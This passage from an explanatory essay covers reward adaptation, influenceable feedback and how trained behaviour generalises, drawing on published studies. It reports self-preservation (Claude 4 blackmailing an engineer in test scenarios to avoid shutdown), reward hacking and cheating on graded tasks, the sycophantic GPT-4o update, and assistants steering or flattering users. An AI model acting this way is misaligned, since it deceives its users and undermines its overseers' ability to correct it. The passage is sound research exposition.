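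Asking for help can be better than either crossing the lava or avoiding it. In the original lava example, crossing saves 4 points with a probability of 90% and loses 15 otherwise, for an average gain of 2.1 over the detour. If the robot first asks somebody who knows whether the lava is safe, the average gain is 3.6, before any penalty for asking. Asking is therefore better than crossing if the penalty is less than 1.5 points. With no penalty, asking is better as long as the person is wrong less than 29% of the time.

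Hadfield-Menell analyses a general version of this choice. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. Let $\theta$ be the action's value to the person, with switching off worth 0, and let $\pi(\theta)$ be the probability that the person allows it. If the robot's belief about $\theta$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

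$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E\left[\pi'(\theta)\right]-|\mu|\,P(\text{the person overrules the robot's own choice})$$

Waiting is worth more when the robot is more uncertain and when the person's decisions depend more closely on the action's value. It is worth less when the person often overrules choices that the robot expects to be good. If the robot is certain that lava is harmless, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the robot expects to gain nothing by waiting, however reliable the person is.

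## Does continual reward adaptation solve the problem?

Asking about lava helps a robot with one decision, but a developer can also revise the reward itself whenever new situations provide evidence. How much this helps depends on which reward values the developer revises and who supplies the evidence.

### Three kinds of update

A developer can change the reward profile, the reward model or the value table, which is the standard for judging the other two.

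In Agarwal and colleagues' coding experiment, a controller adjusts only the profile, looking for rewards that raise PV under a fixed table. Any error in the table carries over to the result. Let $V^*(o)$ be what an outcome is really worth to the principal, $V(o)$ the table's entry, and $e(o)=V(o)-V^*(o)$ the error. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{PV}_V(\pi)=\mathrm{PV}_{V^*}(\pi)+\mathbb E_\pi[e(o)]$$

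The controller raises the sum on the right, so it favours outcomes that the table overrates along with outcomes that the principal values.

Suppose one profile produces a solver that attempts every problem and is right 15% of the time, with an auditor that catches 80% of its errors and raises no false alarms. This profile's PV under the table is 0.32. Another profile produces a solver that always abstains, with a PV of 0.1, so the controller chooses the first. But if the table values a caught error at 0.5 when its true value to the principal is 0, the first profile's true PV is −0.02, and the controller has chosen the worse profile. More training runs would not correct the choice, because the controller scores every run with the same table. If no entry is wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the true PV of the chosen profile is at most $2\epsilon$ below that of the best available one. To reduce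 $\epsilon$, the developer needs new judgements from the principal.

### Fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers

When training has moved the policy's answers away from the reward model's data, the most direct remedy is to update the reward model repeatedly. The developer samples answers from the current policy, asks people to compare them, refits the reward model with the new comparisons, trains the policy further, and repeats the process. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MetaRM* that the developers of Meta's Llama 2 worked this way, but that collecting new data continuously takes a lot of time and money.

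The choice of pairs also matters. In the earlier example of a dangerous request, a reward model overrated a harmful answer in an odd style, and a policy trained with a weak divergence penalty gave that answer 69% of the time. About 43% of random pairs from this policy contain one harmful answer and one refusal, so annotators would expose the mistake quickly. But if the policy always gives the harmful answer, every pair contains two harmful answers. The comparisons then provide no information about refusals, and the developer has to include answers from earlier versions of the policy.

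### Reusing the old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reweights existing preference labels instead of collecting new ones. When a reward model can't match every preference, the best compromise depends on which pairs are in its data. A reward model fitted to the starting model's answers is therefore usually not the best fit for the current policy's answers.

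*Importance weighting* corrects for this. If the starting model $\pi_1$ wrote answers $a$ and $b$ to prompt $s$, and $\pi_i$ is the current policy, the comparison gets the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\pi_i(b\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)\,\pi_1(b\mid s)}$$

Pairs that the current policy would write more often get more weight. The developer can compute the weights without new answers or labels, because both models assign a probability to every answer.

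The drawback is that a few comparisons can carry most of the weight. Suppose the data contain 10,000 comparisons of the starting model's replies to the dangerous request. On average, about two of them pair a refusal with the odd answer. Once the policy gives that answer 69% of the time, each such pair has a weight of about 2,100, and two of them make up over 80% of the total. There is also a 14% chance that the data contain no such pair, and then no weighting can help. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight, so keeping the bound the same after a tenfold increase in that weight takes roughly a hundred times as many comparisons.

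In their language-model experiments, they therefore limit the weights and raise them to the power 0.001. This would bring a weight of 2,100 to within 1% of 1, leaving little of the correction, although long answers can have much larger ratios, which would keep more of it. They retrain the reward model after each stage of policy training, and penalise the next policy for moving away from the latest one rather than from the original. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat reference answers.

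| Task and model | Standard reinforcement learning | Three stages with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. The answers were judged by a larger reward model rather than by people, and only the first row averages several training runs. The comparison also tests the weights and the new penalty together, and the penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point whether or not the weights are right.

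*MetaRM* uses unlabelled answers from the current policy. Dou and colleagues noticed that a reward model's scores for these answers become more alike as training goes on. Each step of their method first nudges the reward model's parameters to spread these scores out. It then computes the ordinary loss on the original human comparisons at the nudged parameters, and applies the resulting correction to the original parameters. This is meant to make the reward model learn more from old comparisons that also help to separate the new answers.

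After each round, human judges compared the trained model with the starting model. On harmlessness, the trained model won 48%, 63%, 72% and 68% of comparisons in rounds one to four. On helpfulness, its win rate peaked at 69% in round three. On summaries, it peaked at 77% in round four and fell to 69% in round five. The old comparisons therefore supported improvement for several rounds, but not indefinitely.

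Spreading the scores is also a different goal from ranking the answers correctly. Two equally good answers should have similar scores. In the dangerous-request example, the reward model already scores the worse answer half a point higher, and widening that gap would strengthen the wrong preference.

### Unlabelled examples from a new setting

The same idea can apply when the prompts change. A developer may have many labelled comparisons in English but only unlabelled text in Korean. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes DIAL, a method for training a reward model on both. One part of the network, the critic, learns to measure the distance between the two kinds of text in the model's internal representation. The language model learns to shrink that distance, while a reward layer learns from the labelled comparisons. If training succeeds, the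 reward layer can no longer rely on features that distinguish the two kinds of text.

| Transfer | Labels from old setting only | DIAL | Labels from new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Clean text to noisy internet posts | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

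The first three rows give accuracy. DIAL succeeded most clearly on translation, where it matched a model trained on comparisons in the new languages. On long essays, two simpler methods had slightly higher rank correlations than DIAL, and all three were far below the model with labelled essays.

Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound. If $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the errors in the old and new settings, $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change between similar texts, and $W_1$ is the distance between the settings, then

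$$\epsilon_T\le\epsilon_S+\tfrac12 K\,W_1$$

This can hold only if the better answer in one setting corresponds to the better answer in the other. In the earlier example of a robot and a drawer, opening the drawer is progress in one task and a setback in the other, and unlabelled recordings can't reveal this reversal. A method that made recordings of the two tasks indistinguishable would reduce $W_1$ to zero, but a reward that was perfect for opening the drawer would still be wrong about closing it every time.

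### When users change their minds

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, November 2026) studied a case where preferences changed but inputs did not. It used a dataset in which 1,500 people had rated answers from 21 language models. A small network predicted how a particular user would rate each of four answers, chose one, and then received only that answer's rating. After initial training, the researchers inverted some users' ratings, so that their former favourites became their least favourite answers.

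Without further updates, the gap between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 when half the users had changed, and 0.42 when three quarters had. With updates, the gap stayed below 0.03. The next table shows the average rating of the chosen answers.

| Method | Nobody changed | Half changed | Three quarters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.681 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| Updates, always choosing the highest prediction | 0.684 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
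| No updates | 0.664 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Random choice | 0.554 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

When three quarters of users had changed, the outdated model chose worse than chance. Plain updating was about as well calibrated as PEARL but earned lower ratings. A system can accurately predict the ratings of the answers it chooses without ever detecting that the user would now prefer another.

PEARL therefore sometimes chooses answers in order to learn about them. It ranks each answer by

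$$\text{predicted rating}+\gamma\times\text{recent error for this user}\times\text{uncertainty about this answer}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of exploration. When a prediction is wrong by more than usual, the method also increases its uncertainty about answers with similar features, without discarding what it knows about other features. A user who now wants longer answers probably still wants accurate ones. Methods that discarded all old data after a fixed time did much worse, with average ratings of 0.560 at best when half the users had changed.

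However, the recovery was slow. The experiment went through the same interactions ten times. With half the users changed, PEARL averaged 0.544 after the first pass, compared with 0.541 without updates, and reached 0.641 only after the tenth. The calibration figures also come from after the tenth pass. Real users don't have the same conversation ten times, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a deployed system would recover. It also doesn't test the effect of mistaken or manipulated feedback, because the inverted ratings were correct by construction.

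### Tests before a new reward takes effect

An update can introduce its own errors. *G-CAST* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests each change before it is used in training. The system maintains an assistant that helps businesses buy goods on an Alibaba platform. Over four periods, the assistant went from 4 tools to 23. A model that was never updated scored 0.91 on requests from the first period, 0.64 across all four, and 0.19 on the newest.

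The old reward had also become unreliable. An audit of high-scoring runs found two recurring faults: the assistant searched properly but then either misused the results or gave prices, links or phone numbers that the search had not returned. In the first group, 84% of the high scores were undeserved, and in the second, 82%. The developers added a penalty for unsupported details, in effect giving such answers their own row in the reward table.

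Each proposed reward must pass four checks. It must score examples of the suspected fault correctly and still judge known good runs correctly. The developers also rescore recorded runs under the old and new versions to see what changes, and replay runs to check that the new code works in practice. They then do a trial training run with the new reward and accept the resulting model only if it does well on both old and new requests.

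Yu and colleagues compared this process with two alternatives, starting from the same model and training data. Keeping the old reward gave an overall score of 0.881, and the assistant chose the right procedure for 69% of requests. A single update without later checks gave 0.893 and 70%, and repeated updates with checks gave 0.929 and 87%.

Part of this advantage may come from the scoring, because all three models were scored with the final version of the reward, and only the third had trained on the successive revisions that led to it. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the additional updates. The checks did reject two proposed rewards and three trained models, and the process cut human auditing effort from about two person-days to 30 minutes per round.

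Yu and colleagues changed what counts as good behaviour, whereas *Terminal-RSI* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed only how training rewards progress towards a fixed goal. The paper trained an agent that uses typed computer commands. Its training covered 46 families of tasks, each with its own automatic checks, and the goal was to pass the complete final test. The first reward was $P/D$, where $P$ is the number of checks passed and $D$ is a typical number for that family. Under this rule, failed attempts received half of all the reward, and 158 of them scored at least 1.

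The second reward was

$$S+\frac{P}{P+D'}$$

where $S$ is 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise, and $D'$ is a revised number for each family. Partial progress can now never earn as much as success. The researchers doubled $D'$ for eight families in which failures had scored highly, which lowers partial credit. They quartered it for nine families with long tasks and low scores, gave one family a newly calculated number, and left the other 28 alone. Then they froze the table for the whole training phase.

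Rescoring 4,352 recorded attempts reduced the failures' share of the total reward from 50.09% to 28.72%. The new formula accounts for the drop, because the revised numbers alone slightly raised the failures' share in exchange for more credit on long tasks. The trained agent improved, but its starting point and learning rate also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the new table.

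### A reward that should stay fixed

If the effects of a system's actions change but its principal's goal doesn't, the system needs to learn the new effects but may not need a new reward. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez, 2026) simulated three such cases. A rover's front wheel locked, a spacecraft lost three of its twelve thrusters, and a robot arm's screwdriver bent by 15 degrees. Each machine still had to reach the same target, but its old commands no longer had the expected effects.

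Before the damage, each agent trained in varied simulations where the designers could calculate the true reward. It learned a *world model*, which predicts what each action will do and what reward will follow. A real robot far from Earth often can't measure the true reward, so after the damage the researchers froze the reward predictor and updated only the predictions of movement. The agent then practised inside the updated world model.

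Performance recovered at first in all three tasks, while agents that didn't adapt failed badly. It then became unstable and declined during the hour of adaptation, most clearly in the spacecraft and screwdriver tasks. It stayed below that of agents with access to the true reward. Orsula and colleagues suggest that the updates gradually changed the internal description of the situation that the frozen predictor relied on. Keeping the reward fixed was right, but the predictor also needed the meaning of its inputs to stay the same.

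### Learning new preferences without losing old ones

Training on new comparisons can also erase what a model learned from earlier ones. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on six preference datasets in turn, including instruction following, harmlessness and truthfulness. After ordinary sequential training, the model scored an average of 13.36 points lower on earlier datasets than it had just after learning them. With their method, it scored 0.91 points higher.

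The method replays a sample of old comparisons alongside the new ones. It also multiplies the usual loss by $(1-\sigma(r))^2$, where $r$ is the margin by which the model's implied reward favours the preferred answer. This factor is 0.91 at a margin of −3 and 0.002 at a margin of 3, so the model hardly changes in response to comparisons it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. After each dataset, the method removes minor components of the parameter update and halves the part that lies in the same directions as earlier updates.

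At the end of training, average performance across all six datasets was 37.7, close to the 38.0 from training on them together, while sequential training reached only 22.3. Another method forgot even less but finished at 18.8 because it learned little, so retention alone would be a poor target.

*COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) treats retention as a constraint. For each old task, the researchers store a sample of prompts and the relative probabilities that the best policy for that task would give to the available answers. While the model learns a new task, a Lagrange multiplier rises whenever the model moves too far from the stored probabilities. This is the method described earlier for a firm with a limit on wrong answers. The researchers report results comparable to repeated reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they treat as the upper bound.

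Both methods assume that the old preferences still hold. If a user once wanted brief answers but now wants detail, the model needs to forget the old preference, and a constraint that protects it would make that harder. A developer can't tell from the data alone whether a preference has changed or depends on context. If the user wants brevity on a phone and detail at a desk, the solution is to give the reward model the context as an input. The developer may need to ask which explanation is right before deciding what to preserve.

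### How fast should the reward change?

Slow updates leave a system working with outdated scores. Feedback may also arrive late, since a bug in an accepted program can take months to appear. A developer could use an earlier signal, such as whether the customer accepted the program, but the link between acceptance and quality may also change. Yu and colleagues' process cut the time from a new request to an accepted model from about a week to two days, but this helps only with faults that somebody can recognise within two days.

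Fast updates cause trouble when the policy needs time to respond. For the firm that adjusts its penalty $\lambda$ to hold wrong answers at 10%, the right penalty on the harder questions was 0.88. Near that value, raising the penalty by 0.1 lowers the share of wrong answers by about 1.6 percentage points once the assistant has adapted. If the assistant adapts immediately, small deviations from the right penalty die out for any step size $\eta$ below about 12.5. The limit falls to 6.3 if the assistant's behaviour always lags one update behind, and to 0.94 if it lags ten updates behind. Above the limit, the firm keeps correcting errors that the assistant hasn't had time to fix, and the penalty swings back and forth.

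Each replacement of the reward model makes the training system's estimates of how much reward to expect obsolete, and frequent replacements would leave those estimates permanently unreliable. One response is to let training catch up between replacements. Ackermann and colleagues found that it worked well to train the policy until it stopped improving before they replaced the reward model. Yang and colleagues likewise began each phase by updating only the reward estimates four times, while the agent's policy stayed fixed.

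### Feedback that the system can influence

The methods so far treat feedback as evidence about preferences, but a system that learns its reward while acting can affect that evidence. Suppose half of an assistant's users want brief answers and half want detailed ones. A brief answer scores 10 points with a user who wants brevity, a detailed answer scores 5 with a user who wants detail, and the wrong kind scores 0. The assistant can ask users a neutral question about which kind they want, which everyone answers truthfully, and then earn 7.5 points on average by giving them that kind.

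The assistant could instead ask, "You'd like the short version, wouldn't you?" Suppose 80% of the users who want detail also say yes. If the reward-learning process treats replies as accurate, 90% of users appear to want brevity, and the assistant's expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. The true value is 5.5. Even if the leading question lowered the score by one point, whichever the user preferred, the assistant would still score higher by asking it.

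*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions that rule this out. The paper defines a learning process as *unriggable* if its expected final reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The leading question breaks this condition because it raises the expected weight on brevity from 50% to 90%.

A second condition, *uninfluenceability*, requires the process to learn about facts that the agent doesn't control. Let $\mu$ be a possible environment, including what its users want, and $h$ the history of what the agent has done and observed. The process is uninfluenceable if its beliefs about the reward $R$ have the form

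$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

for some fixed assignment $P(R\mid\mu)$. Actions can then change what the agent finds out about the environment, but not which reward goes with each environment. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because average beliefs after new evidence must equal the beliefs held before it. The converse also holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

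In the example, such a process would account for the wording of the question. A yes to the leading question would raise the probability that a user wants brevity from 50% to only 56%. The assistant would expect 5.5 points from asking the leading question and 7.5 from asking the neutral one, so it would ask the neutral one. Armstrong and colleagues also show how to repair an influenceable process by learning what the process would have concluded if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Both solutions require a good model of how the agent's actions affect people's answers. If the developers believe the leading question is neutral, the calculation fails as before.

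The conditions are also harder to apply when a system changes what people want and not just what they say. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this by making the user's reward function part of the state, so an action can change it.

A writing assistant's user might at first value honest criticism at 2 points a week and flattery at 0, but value flattery at 5 after a week of it. Over ten weeks, constant flattery scores 45 points by the user's preferences at the time, and honest criticism scores 20. By the user's original preferences, flattery scores 0. More accurate feedback would not settle which preferences to use, since the user sincerely likes flattery by the end.

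Always using the initial preferences would ignore changes that happen for good reasons, as when a student comes to enjoy a subject. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define alignment when preferences change. Each one either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that it rules out useful help. Planning over a shorter period can reduce the incentive to change preferences. If the writing assistant looked only one week ahead, criticism would score 2 and flattery 0. This wouldn't help with a user who already likes flattery, because flattery would score well immediately.

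### The GPT-4o update

Feedback can push a system in the wrong direction even if the system has no plan to influence people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic* (too ready to please). According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

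The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It also saw signs that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

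Adding the new signal could reverse a preference in the combined reward even if the signal is right about what users liked. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. A weighted average of the two scores the flattering answer higher once user ratings have more than a quarter of the weight, even though neither signal has changed.

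OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small-scale test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no deployment evaluation specifically for sycophancy and decided to release the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behavioural problems as reasons to block a release.

In this episode, the reward was adapted to fresh feedback from real users, as several of the methods above recommend. But the users' momentary ratings were a poor substitute for the principal's preferences, and the small-scale test relied on much the same kind of approval as the new training signal. A regression check like those in *G-CAST* could have caught the change only if it had included examples of unwanted agreement.

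### Should deployed systems keep learning?

The 2026 position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning should keep learning after deployment. The failures of Alibaba's unmodified assistant, the outdated rating model and the damaged robots support this argument, because no developer could have prepared for every such change before release.

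Continual adaptation is easier to justify for some updates than for others. A robot can learn from its own movements that a wheel has locked, and its mistakes about this soon become visible, but it can't learn from those movements that its owner no longer wants it to cross the path. An assistant can learn from ratings that a user wants longer answers, but ratings are weaker evidence that longer answers serve the user better. An automatic process can therefore update predictions about the world fairly freely, but a change to the value table needs evidence not already shaped by the system's training.

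A developer could obtain such evidence by keeping some of the principal's judgements out of training. Before each update, the developer could show the principal, or people chosen to represent them, answers from the old and new versions in random order. If they preferred the old version in 58% of 200 comparisons, which is more than two standard errors from an even split, that would be evidence against the update even if the new version scored higher under the updated reward. The developer would have to replace the questions regularly, because repeatedly choosing updates that pass the same test gradually turns the test into another training signal.

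## What makes a value specification carry over to new settings?

Every update to a reward takes time and new judgements, so developers would prefer a specification that rarely needs updating. Candidate specifications differ in what they rely on staying the same when the setting changes. This constant could be how a feature's importance depends on its surroundings, what the person was trying to achieve, what causes an outcome to be good, or the reasons for wanting that outcome.

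### Recording what a value depends on

A robot carrying things around a kitchen can pass over a stove that is off but should keep away from one that is hot. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) argues that the user prefers safety to speed in both cases, and that what changes is how much the distance to the stove matters for safety.

The method learns calibrated features separately from their weights. A *calibrated feature* is an ordinary measurement, such as closeness to the stove, adjusted based on the rest of the scene. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights represent the user's priorities.

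Suppose closeness and heat both run from 0 to 1, the calibrated feature is their product, and a detour around the stove lowers the reward by 2 points. A user in a hurry might give the feature a weight of 1, and a careful user a weight of 5. Directly above a stove at heat 0.6, the penalties are 0.6 and 3, so the robot makes the detour only for the careful user. When the stove is off, the robot takes the direct route for both. A new user has to supply only a weight, because the link between closeness and heat carries over.

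The robot learns this link by showing a person two scenes and asking in which one it better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also answer that the scenes are equal, which helps the robot learn where the feature doesn't matter.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested calibrated features with simulated users and a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The alternative was a single shared network, trained on up to 50 different rewards, that had to learn the effects of context by itself. After equal amounts of initial training, both methods learned ten new rewards from comparisons. Calibrated features needed a tenth as many comparisons for the same accuracy, and were up to 15% more accurate with only five to ten comparisons. Part of this advantage came from the set-up, since the gap was widest when only one feature depended on context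 and that feature was identified for the method, and it narrowed when all three features depended on context.

Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences. They rated the calibrated features above the plain ones, and the ratings levelled off after about 50 questions. Six of them broadly agreed on how far to keep a sharp utensil from a person, but the other six described five variations, so a context learned from one user may not suit the next.

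The method can account only for circumstances that the robot measures and that varied during teaching. Even then, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that randomly chosen scenes sometimes failed to teach the robot that distance doesn't matter when the stove is off, the example that originally motivated the method. Someone also has to supply features that people can understand.

### Inferring the person's intent

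Objects that nobody listed are a harder case. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and next time, the table holds modelling clay, a dish scrubber and a toothbrush. The scrubber looks most like a paintbrush, and "toothbrush" is the most similar word, but the person wants the robot to pack the clay.

Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, use a language model, GPT-4o, to work out the intent first. It receives records of the person's demonstrations beside other ways of moving through the same scene, such as the shortest path, and writes a summary such as "pack art supplies". For each new object, it then decides whether the object plays the same role under that intent. The robot treats the clay as if it were a paintbrush and the toothbrush as a distraction, and scores the result with its old reward. If $\xi'$ is a path in the new scene and $f$ makes these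 substitutions, the new reward is

$$\tilde R(\xi')=R\big(f(\xi')\big)$$

Across four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this reward picked the preferred of two paths more often than rewards based on similar images, similar words, or the same language model without the summary of intent. It beat the best alternative by 20% on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on two simpler tasks. In a smaller test with a physical robot arm, it also favoured the right objects.

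A demonstration with a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but only the first includes clay. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may choose the wrong level of generality and that their system doesn't abstain when it is unsure. They also bound the error from substitution. If $K$ is the similarity of the two situations, from 0 to 1, and the reward changes by at most $L$ for each unit of dissimilarity, the error per step is at most $L(1-K)$. But in the experiments, the language model assigns $K = 1$ to every object it accepts. This makes the bound zero, so the guarantee depends on the language model's decision being right. The robot also ignores differences that the summary leaves out, so it would pack wet clay on top of a sketchbook as readily as it would pack a brush there.

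### Relying on causes

*GIFT* relies on a language model to judge what matters. Another approach is to look for evidence of what matters in the data. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to identify which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting signs of the disease. The hospital predicted the diagnosis in training but didn't cause it, so the correlation might not hold elsewhere.

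*Invariant learning* is a way to look for such correlates by comparing groups of data. Suppose annotators choose the correct answer in 80% of comparisons, whatever its length. On school questions, the correct answer is the longer one in 90% of pairs, so annotators choose the longer answer 74% of the time. On specialists' questions, the correct answer is the longer one in only 30% of pairs, so they choose the longer answer 38% of the time. Correctness predicts their choices equally well in both groups, but length predicts them in opposite directions. Requiring a reward model to use the same rule in both groups therefore discourages it from using length, while fitting it only to school questions would encourage it to do so.

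The test fails if a correlate matches the correct answer equally often in every group. If the correct answer had been the longer one in 90% of pairs in both groups, length would have looked as stable as correctness. A developer can then create the missing variation by changing one property of an answer at a time, but only for correlates they already suspect. The artificial frames in Armstrong's game, which showed rescues without a growing bar, worked this way.

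In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that any agent that decides nearly optimally under a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The closer its decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be.

The idea of the proof is that an observer could recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose the assistant's scores are +1, 0 and −1 as before, and a shift makes the questions harder. An observer mixes in questions that the assistant is sure to get right, without letting it tell the two kinds apart. If it starts to answer when these make up a third of the total, its average score there must be zero:

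$$\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac23\,(2p-1)=0$$

This gives $p=0.25$, so the assistant acts as if it will get a quarter of the harder questions right. Repeating this for other changes would show what effect its behavior implies each one will have.

The theorem takes the agent's utility function as given. It concerns knowledge of how the world works, which doesn't determine what the results are worth. So although a robust system needs a causal model, the model can't supply its values. The proof also covers only decisions that affect the score directly, not those that first change the environment.

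### Varying the training situations

Developers usually try to break correlations by training on many kinds of situations. Too little variety can cause failures in new settings. In tests that put AI agents into fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's language model Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* attributes this largely to alignment training that consisted almost entirely of chat and included no agentic tool use. That training had been sufficient while people mostly used the models for chat.

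Training a model on examples like the case it failed can fix that case but leave problems in other settings. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on staged scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, similar to those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

OpenAI added a small share of realistic conversations from health care, law, education and other fields to its usual reinforcement learning, and rewarded traits such as honesty and fairness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. The traits spread well beyond the subjects used to teach them. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests of deception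 and reward hacking, and training without any health or science data improved results on health benchmarks.

Bad behavior learned in training can also spread to new settings, though how far varies. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in general, recommending theft as a way to make money. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", on the company's worst tasks, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused by telling it that its work would be graded and making the grader visible.

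*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to analyse such effects. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to track how common a trait becomes during training. If $z$ is 1 for answers that show the trait and 0 for the others, $r$ is the reward, and each step multiplies an answer's frequency by $e^{\eta r}$ before rescaling, then for a small $\eta$ the share of answers with the trait changes by about

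$$\Delta\bar z\approx\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,r)$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are good and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. If 60% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones contain lists, the covariance between reward and containing a list is 0.05. With $\eta=0.2$, one step makes lists about one percentage point more common, although the reward doesn't depend on them. The paper's simulations used the same reward throughout and varied only how a trait correlated with quality. Traits spread when they accompanied good actions and faded when they accompanied bad ones, but a trait that no action displayed could not spread or fade.

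Training on varied tasks helps because the effects of different tasks add up. If lists appear in good answers in half the tasks and in bad answers in the other half, the effects on list use cancel. Traits that go with high reward in every task keep getting stronger. These include doing the task well, but also working out what the grader will reward and supplying that.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing power favours general strategies such as seeking reward. For example, suppose each kind of task has its own trick, which the model tries in 1% of attempts at that task, and the model reasons about the grader in 0.01% of all attempts. With ten kinds of task, each trick earns reward in 0.1% of all attempts, ten times as often as the reasoning. With 1,000 kinds, each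 trick earns reward in only 0.001% of all attempts, and the reasoning gets ten times as much reinforcement as any one trick. The two are equal at 100 kinds, because the model starts out trying each trick on its own task 100 times as often as it reasons about the grader. *Physics of RL* finds a similar threshold in a toy model, where even a very rare tendency to think about reward can take over if training is diverse enough.

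Seeking reward and doing the task well both work in every setting, so counting the settings where each works doesn't show that reward-seeking will win. If every reward is correct, both earn the same amount, and training can't favor one over the other. But if 2% of the tests accept a bad solution, a reward-seeking model gains a little on those tests and loses nothing elsewhere. Varied training settings therefore also need accurate rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several goals that training could reinforce in this way.

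Evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and used artificial documents to teach each one that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. It was a course project on a different model, so it does not contradict the first result, but it limits how far one can generalise from it. The prediction concerns the diversity of tasks, which neither study varied.

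Varied training may also fail to produce a single rule. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that mixing objectives can produce systems that switch between policies depending on the situation, strategies that keep replacing one another, or generalists. Hacker Opus resembles the systems that switch. A developer who tested it only on ungraded requests would have concluded that the bad training had done no harm.

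### Stating principles and reasons

Examples show a model what to do but often fit several reasons for doing it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether written explanations can determine which reason a model learns. Between general training and training on examples of good behaviour, they trained the model on artificial memos, reports and blog posts about its *model spec*, the document that describes how it should behave.

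In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on the same examples of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for American things, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. After both stages of training, the first copy leaned towards pro-American policy positions, while the second preferred accessible products in unrelated areas such as art and fashion.

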